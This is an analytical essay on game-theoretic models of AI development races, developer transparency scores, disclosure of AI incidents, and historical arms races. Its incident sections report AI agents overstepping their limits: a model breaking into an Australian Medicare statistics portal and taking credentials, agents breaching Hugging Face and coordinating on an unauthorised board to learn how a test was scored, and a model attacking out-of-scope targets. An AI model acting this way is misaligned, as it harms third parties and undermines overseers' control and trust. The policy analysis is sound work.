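Armstrong and colleagues assumed that both teams knew each other's capabilities when they derived the safety level that a leader can keep. They also worked out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, and if no team knows any capability, including its own. In 2013 they thought this last case described AI research fairly well, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

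Their formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams. The higher the maximum capability (µ), the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

| Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
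| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows anything. A team's weak precautions hurt it only if it wins. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning, so it has good reason to be careful, while a team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it risks less by taking weak precautions.

Learning the rival's capability as well can make the race safer or more dangerous. In the third row, a team that knows only its own capability takes full precautions whenever that capability is above 2, so the winner is careless only if both teams are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. If the teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the follower is within 1 of it, which happens 44 per cent of the time. In the fourth row, neither team is ever capable enough to take full precautions when it knows only its own capability,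 but a leader that knows both takes them when its lead is large enough.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when skill matters little and enmity between them is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

Teams may still keep a promise they have already made when they later learn the gap between them. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to the same model a pledge by the winner to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Suppose the share is half, enmity is 1, and each firm considers money going to good causes only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. The firms then behave as if enmity were 0.56, and a leader with a gap of 0.3 can keep a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.3. Bova and colleagues find that firms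 rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. But their calculation assumes that the winner pays, and they acknowledge that a firm with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### When the better side can still lose

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds an element of chance. In its model two states compete, and a number called decisiveness determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a decisiveness of 1, a state with a lead of 0.3, after allowing for the slowdown from its precautions, wins 57 per cent of the time. That rises to 86 per cent with a decisiveness of 6 and to almost 100 per cent with 20.

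The effect of seeing a rival's capability depends on decisiveness, meaning how far capability rather than luck settles the race. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that seeing both capabilities is riskier than seeing only one's own when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. Two states that see they are level cut their precautions sharply if the smallest advantage settles the race. As luck matters more, the same cut gains them much less, so both quickly restore their precautions. A weak state that can't see its rival has less reason to change its behaviour in response.

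The harm from openness may also be small. With the capability range in that example (µ = 1.44), Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent in both conditions when the better performer always wins. A wider range of capabilities increases the difference, as the table shows.

Adding luck to the model also supports Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader's safety level. Without luck, the formula gives only the best case, because the follower may take no precautions. If luck plays any part, there is only one equilibrium, and the leader's safety level approaches the formula's value as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

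Decisiveness may rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and researchers in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the first bombs would take, and they then put speed ahead of safety. If AI follows this pattern, letting rivals see each other's capabilities would help early on but do harm near the end. Steady trends such as METR's suggest that progress in AI as a whole has become more predictable, but a company can't use them to predict whether a small advantage will get it to the next breakthrough first.

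Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply the model to past races, with mixed success. Their example of private information with a large gap is the American missile build-up after 1957, when Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles he did not have. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the Americans believed something false as well as lacking information, and states in the model don't hold false beliefs. The case is therefore better evidence for the danger of unverified boasts than for the danger of secrecy.

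### Sharing knowledge that closes the gap

A developer that publishes its source code shows a rival how far it has got and helps the rival catch up. Nick Bostrom, one of Armstrong's co-authors, argued in 2017 that the effect of openness depends on what developers share. Openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for everyone, but openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if its safety method slowed it down or reduced performance at all.

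In the Armstrong model, disclosure can reduce safety by shrinking the leader's lead, even if both sides already knew each other's capabilities exactly. For example, if a leader with an enmity of 0.5 publishes methods that shrink its lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the safety level it can keep falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

A leader could also share technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return. Under some conditions the pact enforces itself, because each side does better by keeping it. For AI, the difficulty would be finding discoveries that are valuable enough to satisfy the follower but would not help it build the technology it had given up.

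### A race in which both sides can slow down

In the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its precautions once, but real developers can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a September working paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time.

Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it moves above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. If the firm pauses, the danger remains until the threshold catches up, because the firm still has the system it built.

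A firm's profit at any moment is

profit = e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

where a is larger than b, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They value future profits less than present ones, at a discount rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare firms that "race", always developing at full speed, with firms that "pace", advancing along the safety threshold once they are level. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait. Suppose a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, and the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) is constant above the threshold.

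| Hazard | Condition | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − g)a | Pacing only |

The cutoffs come from two comparisons. Racing firms advance 0.5 faster than pacing ones, and a firm's profits rise by 2 for each unit of its own progress and fall by 1 for each unit of its rival's. If both race, each firm's profits grow 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 faster than if both pace, so both would rather pace together when the hazard is above 0.5. If its rival will race anyway, a firm loses from the rival's progress whatever it does. Its own extra progress is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it keeps racing unless the hazard is above 1. Above 1, a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, because the leader's own system is the source of the danger.

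At a hazard of 0.9, pacing from the threshold is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing 0.345, measured against its current profit. Both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same payoff from racing, in which the leader is on the threshold and slightly ahead. If the leader waits, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. Waiting is better for the leader only if the follower then slows down too. If the follower keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340 by waiting and 0.345 by racing at once, so it races.

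Racing can end in disaster even when the danger is low. At a hazard of 0.4, the firms race indefinitely, and the chance of disaster within two units of time is 55 per cent. Each firm counts its own lost profits and ignores everybody else's losses. If the firms also counted those losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. This assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Anthropic has argued that developers need powerful models to do safety research. If so, a slowdown would also reduce g, which would weaken the case for pacing.

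### How much delay an agreement can survive

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh next drop the assumption that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. They suppose instead that a firm learns of its rival's progress only after a lag L, when the rival deploys its new model. Both firms pace as long as everything they see is consistent with pacing, and race forever once either sees a breach.

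A firm that starts racing in secret gains (1 − g)L in capability before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but never makes up the difference. Writing λ for a constant hazard, the breach is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − a + bg + λ)s) ds + e^(b(1 − g)L) · ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − a + b + λ)s) ds

The first part is profit from the period in which the rival still paces, and the second is profit after it starts racing. The following calculation applies their formula to the numbers above, with a hazard of 0.9:

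B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9

Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4. Racing in secret is worth the same when e^(−2.4L) is about 0.232, which gives a lag of L ≈ 0.61. Neither firm gains by cheating if the lag is shorter, but if it is longer, a firm does better to race in secret, so the agreement fails even though both firms prefer it to a race. At that lag of 0.61, the cheat's lead of about 0.3 makes its profit roughly 36 per cent higher than it would be against an equally capable rival.

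The same formula gives the longest tolerable lag at other levels of danger:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Deterring cheating requires much faster monitoring when the technology is less dangerous. If the danger is great enough, a firm won't cheat even if nobody would ever notice.

The 0.61 is not a number of months. If the unit were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean that firms cared very little about profits even a year or two away. If firms are more patient, with the discount rate r falling from 3 to 2, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 rises to 0.98.

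Fudenberg and Koh point out that an evaluator embedded in a company, such as someone from METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release, which supports the first step of Amodei's plan. Their result also suggests that longer testing before release could make competitors more suspicious of each other, because if they learn about a model only when it comes out, every extra month of testing lengthens the lag. Evaluators who report during the tests would avoid this.

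The model also assumes that a system creates risk only once the firm deploys it, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If models can be dangerous before they are deployed, a secret race can do harm before the rival finds out about it.

Shorter lags make pacing possible but do not guarantee it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms that see each other's progress perfectly can still race because each expects the other to.

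### Seeing that a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask what two such firms would need to know about each other.

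Here each firm develops at a constant rate, which it can't adjust, until it stops for good. Only further development creates danger, so once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep their profits. A firm cares more about seeing whether its rival has stopped than about seeing its rival's exact level.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, then in any equilibrium neither goes past the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the gain even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that point can therefore count on its rival to stop too.

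If the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival keeps racing and adding to the danger. In an example with a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium when the news takes more than 15 units of time on average. There are still other equilibria in which both firms stop.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it learns. Such firms resemble the hawks in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races. If the news takes two units of time on average, the same example has three zones:

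| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms may still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows |

These thresholds are low because the example is very dangerous. A firm that keeps racing can expect a disaster within about one unit of time, whereas if both firms stop, it keeps its profits for good. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each firm thinks the other is at least 38 per cent likely to be rational. As with the monitoring lag, the firms need more favourable conditions when the technology is less dangerous.

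Faster news that a rival has stopped can also make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose the chance that the rival is rational is about 8 per cent. If the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time, both firms can stop at an agreed date, because waiting to see the other stop would mean running the risk for too long. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, the wait is short enough that each firm would rather see the other stop first, and the agreement fails. Neither firm is willing to stop first, so both race until disaster. If the news takes less than 0.56 units, a firm can stop first because a rational rival will follow quickly.

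No improvement in monitoring removes the need for trust altogether. In this example, a firm won't stop first if it thinks its rival is less than about 5 per cent likely to be rational, however quickly the news arrives.

### What each side sees and what it can do about it

The models seem to give contradictory advice about transparency, but they describe different kinds of knowledge.

| Model | What a side sees | When | What it can do next | Effect of seeing more or sooner |
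|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Both capabilities | Before its only choice | Nothing after that choice | Often riskier between bitter rivals, sometimes safer between milder ones |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Both capabilities | Before its only choice | Nothing after that choice | Safer, unless small leads nearly decide the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | The rival's progress | After a fixed lag | Speed up or slow down | Makes pacing easier to sustain |
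| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Whether the rival has stopped | After a random delay | Stop too | Helps a firm that stops first, but tempts both to wait |

In the Armstrong model, a leader that learns its rival is close can respond only by taking fewer precautions. In the pacing model, it can offer to slow down if the rival does and threaten to speed up if the rival doesn't. The models therefore treat a small gap differently. In the Armstrong model, rivals who are nearly level are the most dangerous pair. In the pacing model, a leader may deliberately let the follower draw level, because two level firms can advance safely together.

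The disagreement depends heavily on whether the race has a finish line. Firms in the pacing model keep to an agreement because they fear years of racing later. If one more breakthrough would give its owner a decisive advantage, a firm could cheat, win, and never face that punishment. An agreement would then need monitoring that reveals cheating while the other side can still respond. Anthropic denies that AI has a finish line. If it is right, the pacing model is the better guide, at least for companies. Armstrong's result is more worrying for anyone who expects the first superintelligence to decide the outcome.

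The models also suggest that a check is more useful if it reports whether a rival has stayed below an agreed limit than if it ranks both sides' best systems in detail. Each side could use a detailed ranking to judge whether cutting corners to get ahead is worth it. A report on the limit reveals less about the gap but still gives each side the information it needs to keep its part of the bargain. The report has to come quickly and cover internal AI models, and the side that receives it needs to be able to respond.

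### When the rivals are states

Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think both of their models may apply to the United States and China. Some of their assumptions fit states less well. A company mainly wants profits, while a government may also want its rival to do badly. The pacing model comes closest to capturing this when b, the harm from the rival's progress, is high.

Stronger rivalry makes pacing a little easier to sustain in this calculation, because two sides that race together gain almost nothing when b is close to a. Raising b from 1 to 1.9, with a still at 2, lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.05 and leaves the second at 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag rises from 0.61 to 0.70. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, greater enmity always lowers safety or leaves it unchanged, because only one side can win. The pacing model requires a to be larger than b,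 so it does not cover a government that cares more about holding its rival back than about its own progress.

Seeing a large gap may not calm bitter rivals either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the follower avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, provided the two states are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A government that saw itself falling far behind could also attack the leader's programme, an option that companies in these models don't have.

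Both states may also deploy dangerous systems, whichever is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this gives each state less reason to be careful, because its own precautions then remove only part of the danger. In one case they model, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, and both states' precautions count equally. Each state then chooses a safety level 45 per cent lower than it would if only the winner's precautions counted, unless it would otherwise have been fully safe.

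Monitoring is also harder between states than between companies in one country. The American government could make its own companies admit evaluators and share the findings with competitors, but China would probably not admit American evaluators to its laboratories. Without them, Washington would learn little about a model that a Chinese laboratory had finished but not released.

Even a government that saw a breach immediately might be unable to respond as the pacing model requires. Both firms in that model have the same top speed, so either can punish the other by racing. If a chip shortage already keeps Chinese laboratories from going faster, Beijing can't credibly threaten to speed up if the United States breaks an agreement. American export controls would then protect the US lead but remove one of the US government's reasons to keep its word.

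## What developers and governments have disclosed since 2024

Outsiders learn most of what they know about an AI system from its developer. By the best-known measure, developers told the public much less in 2025 than in 2024, though part of the drop comes from changes in the measure. In 2026 companies published a good deal about some of their failures, but sometimes only weeks after finding them.

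### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. Thirty-four questions cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

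The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In the first edition, the best scores ranged from only 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2025 IBM got 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. (The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic in one place, but only 46 fits its average.)

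The 17-point fall in the average score probably overstates how much transparency declined. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the rest became stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those four averaged about 22, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49. In 2024 all 14 companies in the index reported their own practices to the researchers, but in 2025 only seven did. Those seven averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. A company that stops reporting is being less open, but its other public documents may be as good as before.

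Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. Meta's score fell 29 points even though it filled in the report both times. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The kind of information that companies publish matters more for governance than their average transparency score. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests at release. None reported how far the test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each gave satisfactory answers to at most three of the 34 questions about what went into their models. The companies whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

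### What stays inside the laboratory

The index covers flagship models that companies were selling in May 2025. It provides little information about research they withhold or models they haven't released.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was imposing a six-month embargo on some research papers it considered strategic. Such an embargo protects Google from competition by OpenAI as well as by Chinese laboratories. Around the same time, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. During those weeks, anyone raising safety objections had to do so without Google's own evidence.

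METR's work in 2026 gives a rough idea of how far internal models can exceed publicly known capabilities. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in March. Anthropic announced the model in April, and METR added the result to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May. About half the time, the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The true gap may be larger, because METR considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours. So for about two months, a few people outside Anthropic had evidence of frontier capabilities that most governments could not have looked up.

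In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, though OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians can check many of the results without access to the model. But the manuscripts don't show how OpenAI trained the model, how much computing it used or whether the model can do anything dangerous.

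The release also let Chinese laboratories know that a model can produce these proofs. OpenAI evidently thought the benefits of publishing outweighed that disadvantage, which is some evidence against the view that rivalry makes companies hide their progress. OpenAI may still be hiding whatever a rival could copy.

### The Medicare breach, by date

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never intended to release. It asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It ran commands there, retrieved internal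 files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show how long the news took to travel:

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | – |
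| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 9 |

The first delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It told Australia 29 days later, by writing to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that officials checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Officials did not confirm that the flaw was real until 15 September.

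OpenAI's email was also too reassuring. It said the company had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which OpenAI published on 28 September, said the model had retrieved some. First notices often contain mistakes like this when they are sent quickly, but OpenAI had taken a month to send this one.

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reports in *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*. An email to a security inbox fits that account because researchers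 normally report software flaws that way.

Nothing in these accounts links the delay to China. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to avoid alarming Beijing with the news that an American model had broken into a government's systems, because on 26 August, 15 days before it wrote to Australia, it published a long report on the much more alarming Hugging Face attack. Legal risk is a more plausible motive, though there is no direct evidence for it either. An Australian government task force is considering, among other things, whether anyone committed an offence, and a company that feared such a finding would want lawyers to check the facts first. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had no working procedure for telling a foreign government that its model had broken into that government's systems.

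Rivalry could have contributed indirectly if the pressure to train new models left too few people to review old runs. OpenAI's American competitors would have created the same pressure.

Australian government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include the Australian one. Tom's Hardware explains that cases involving third parties go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons, although the framework promises an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying public disclosure can give the victim time to repair the flaw, but that doesn't justify waiting to tell the victim.

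### Moves towards disclosure

On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the Hugging Face attack. Together, the reports are the fullest account so far of a serious failure at an AI company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

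OpenAI had little choice but to disclose at least part of this, because Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. In the Australian case, the victim knew nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these suggest that developers disclose faster and more fully when someone else already knows part of what happened.

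The disclosures also affected how Chinese officials see the danger. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) writes that Chinese state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely and a senior cybersecurity official cited the American breakouts when warning of "extreme loss of control". This is some evidence that reporting a failure can make a rival more cautious. But Chan also says the head of China's main security agency pointed to recent OpenAI and Anthropic models when warning that adversaries could attack critical infrastructure. News of what a model can do may therefore make a rival more afraid of both the technology and the country that built it.

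The Next Web reported in September, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on, though nobody had asked it to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The institute published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so the public could not weigh them before the launch.

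American officials also test models, but the public learns the results only if someone publishes them. In autumn 2025, the American testing centre published a detailed evaluation that found DeepSeek's models weaker and less secure than American ones. When a government publishes a rival's weaknesses, it may usefully warn users, but it also helps its country's companies sell their products.

The embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants companies to admit could bring some of this knowledge out sooner. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. How much this helps will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to say, to whom, and whether the company can stop them. An evaluator who had noticed the Medicare breach on 12 August but could report only to OpenAI would not have helped Australia.

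The law now requires some reporting:

- The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Regulators could begin to impose penalties in August 2026. Wan and colleagues note that most of what developers must document goes to officials and business customers, and the public sees little of it.
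- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Large developers must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed in their internal use of models.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

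The California rule covers internal models, which public transparency scores largely miss. But it defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a quiet intrusion into a statistics portal might not count. A law written for such cases would require the developer to notify the victim, with the deadline running from when the developer first has good reason to think its model broke in. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches and had learnt that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

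The planned US–China incident channel would need such rules too, since OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell even the portal's owner.

### What Chinese developers disclose, and to whom

Alibaba scored 26 on the transparency index and DeepSeek 32, so their average is a little below that of the American companies without IBM. The totals hide a large difference in what the companies publish. The table gives the share of questions on each topic that four of them satisfied:

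| Topic | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Computing power | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Safety measures | 0% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 57% | 71% |

The Chinese companies published the weights of these models and described how they built them, while the American companies kept the weights and design secret but described the dangers and their precautions against them. Open weights make up for part of the missing safety information, since anyone with enough computing power can test the model. But outsiders still don't learn what the developer found in its own tests, and they can test the model only after its weights are public, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

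The comparison may be unfair to the Chinese companies. The researchers worked mainly in English, though a Chinese speaker checked for material they had missed. They also acknowledge that some of their questions may assume Western institutions. A company that reports to the Chinese government may get no credit for doing so.

Chinese developers have to disclose a good deal to the state. They must register most new models for public use and put them through a set of tests before release, according to Chan. This is stricter than in the United States, where testing before release is voluntary. But the Chinese rules mainly address political and social risks, such as what a chatbot says about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square and whether users become dependent on it, so a model could pass the tests and still be good at hacking. The rules also apply only to products for the public, not to models that a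 laboratory uses only internally.

China has also tried to limit what its researchers might reveal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that they might disclose confidential information about China's progress, or be detained and used as a bargaining chip by the United States. Rivalry led to secrecy much more directly here than in the Medicare case. Yet Chinese companies were giving away whole models at the same time, so Beijing can't have considered everything about its AI secret. It may have worried more about unpublished plans and about losing the researchers and entrepreneurs.

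### Which motive explains the silence

Companies that say little about their models could be protecting trade secrets, avoiding lawsuits, preventing misuse or keeping information from a rival country. These motives lead to different patterns of disclosure, which can be roughly compared using the transparency scores.

Some companies outside the rivalry between the United States and China are also secretive, which is evidence against rivalry as the main cause. The French company Mistral satisfied none of the 34 questions about what went into its model. Neither did Midjourney, whose image generator has little obvious military value. Trade secrets and fear of lawsuits seem sufficient to explain their silence. The American companies IBM and Writer scored 95 and 72. They sell to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. But IBM estimated that one of its models cost only about $10 million,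 and a foreign government has much less reason to want IBM's secrets than OpenAI's. The scores therefore don't rule out rivalry as a motive for secrecy at the few companies with the most advanced models.

Companies also publish far more about what their models can do than about the risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability scores attract customers, while published evidence of a risk could help someone who later sues. A company worried mainly about China might guard its capability results more closely. Wan and colleagues also connect secrecy about training data to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

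The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold particular details, such as an unpatched software flaw or a way to bypass a safeguard. It doesn't explain why a company would conceal how it handles users' requests to delete their data, or how much water its data centres use, though the water figure might help a competitor estimate computing power. Tran notes that OpenAI cited safety as its reason for releasing GPT-4 in a limited form, which also protected the product from competitors.

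The best evidence that state rivalry causes secrecy is the Chinese government's travel advice and perhaps the White House's request to keep new models from Britain at first. The evidence that rivalry explains companies' routine silence is much weaker. Wan and colleagues list reasons companies gave for not taking part in the index, including being too busy and not being an AI developer. None of the listed reasons involves a foreign rival, though companies don't always give their real reasons.

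The documents tabled in Canberra show what Australian officials wrote to one another and what OpenAI sent them, but not what OpenAI's staff discussed between 12 August and 10 September. An inquiry with the power to demand the staff's messages could find out whether anyone mentioned lawyers, customers or China. Researchers could also compare what a company tells different audiences. A company that briefs American officials fully but tells foreign ones almost nothing is probably worried about other countries or doing what Washington asked. If it tells American officials little as well, it is more likely to be protecting itself.

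Tracking disclosure over time would also help show why companies withhold information. If copyright is the reason for hiding training data, companies should disclose more once courts or settlements have removed the legal risk. If a company hides a method to keep it from China, it should stop guarding the method soon after a Chinese laboratory publishes it. The same would happen if the company were hiding it from American competitors, so a more useful case is a method that every leading American laboratory already has and Chinese ones lack. If a company still guards that method closely, competition with other American laboratories explains little of the secrecy. Researchers would need to ask the same questions every year to make these comparisons, which the index has so far done only in its first two editions.

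## How the AI rivalry compares with earlier arms races

Records of earlier arms races show how fear of a rival affected the time leaders took to decide, the people they told and the alternatives they considered. The records on AI are much less complete, because nobody outside the American and Chinese governments can yet read what their officials write to one another about it.

### What counts as an arms race

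Armed rivalry is ancient, but *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016), by Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, dates arms races to the nineteenth century, when industry began to change weapons so fast that armies and navies felt they had to keep up with each other. An essay in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists describes a race in which the military preparations of two states are "intimately and directly interrelated", meaning that each side builds because the other does. Two states that arm at the same time for separate reasons are not racing, and Nioutsikos warns against assuming that states are in a race just because they are rivals.

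By this definition, the United States and China are in an AI arms race only if each spends more, or hurries more, because of what the other does. High spending in both countries does not show this. The preparations would also have to be military, and most of the money so far has gone into commercial products. The definition does not require a set point at which the race ends. Britain and Germany competed in battleships for more than a decade without anyone naming a number of ships that would end the contest.

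### Whether arms races lead to war

Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, overstated the danger when he later concluded that great armaments lead inevitably to war. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without fighting each other directly. A commentary in War on the Rocks overstates the opposite view, that arms races do not cause war and that every war after a build-up came from the weakness of the side attacked. In 1914, German generals were afraid of Russia's growing strength.

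Statistical studies have also disagreed about how often arms races lead to war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace looked at 99 serious disputes between great powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted many pairs of countries from the two world wars as separate cases. In 1983 Paul Diehl used different counting rules and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars. Of the 13 wars in his data, 10 had no such build-up before them.

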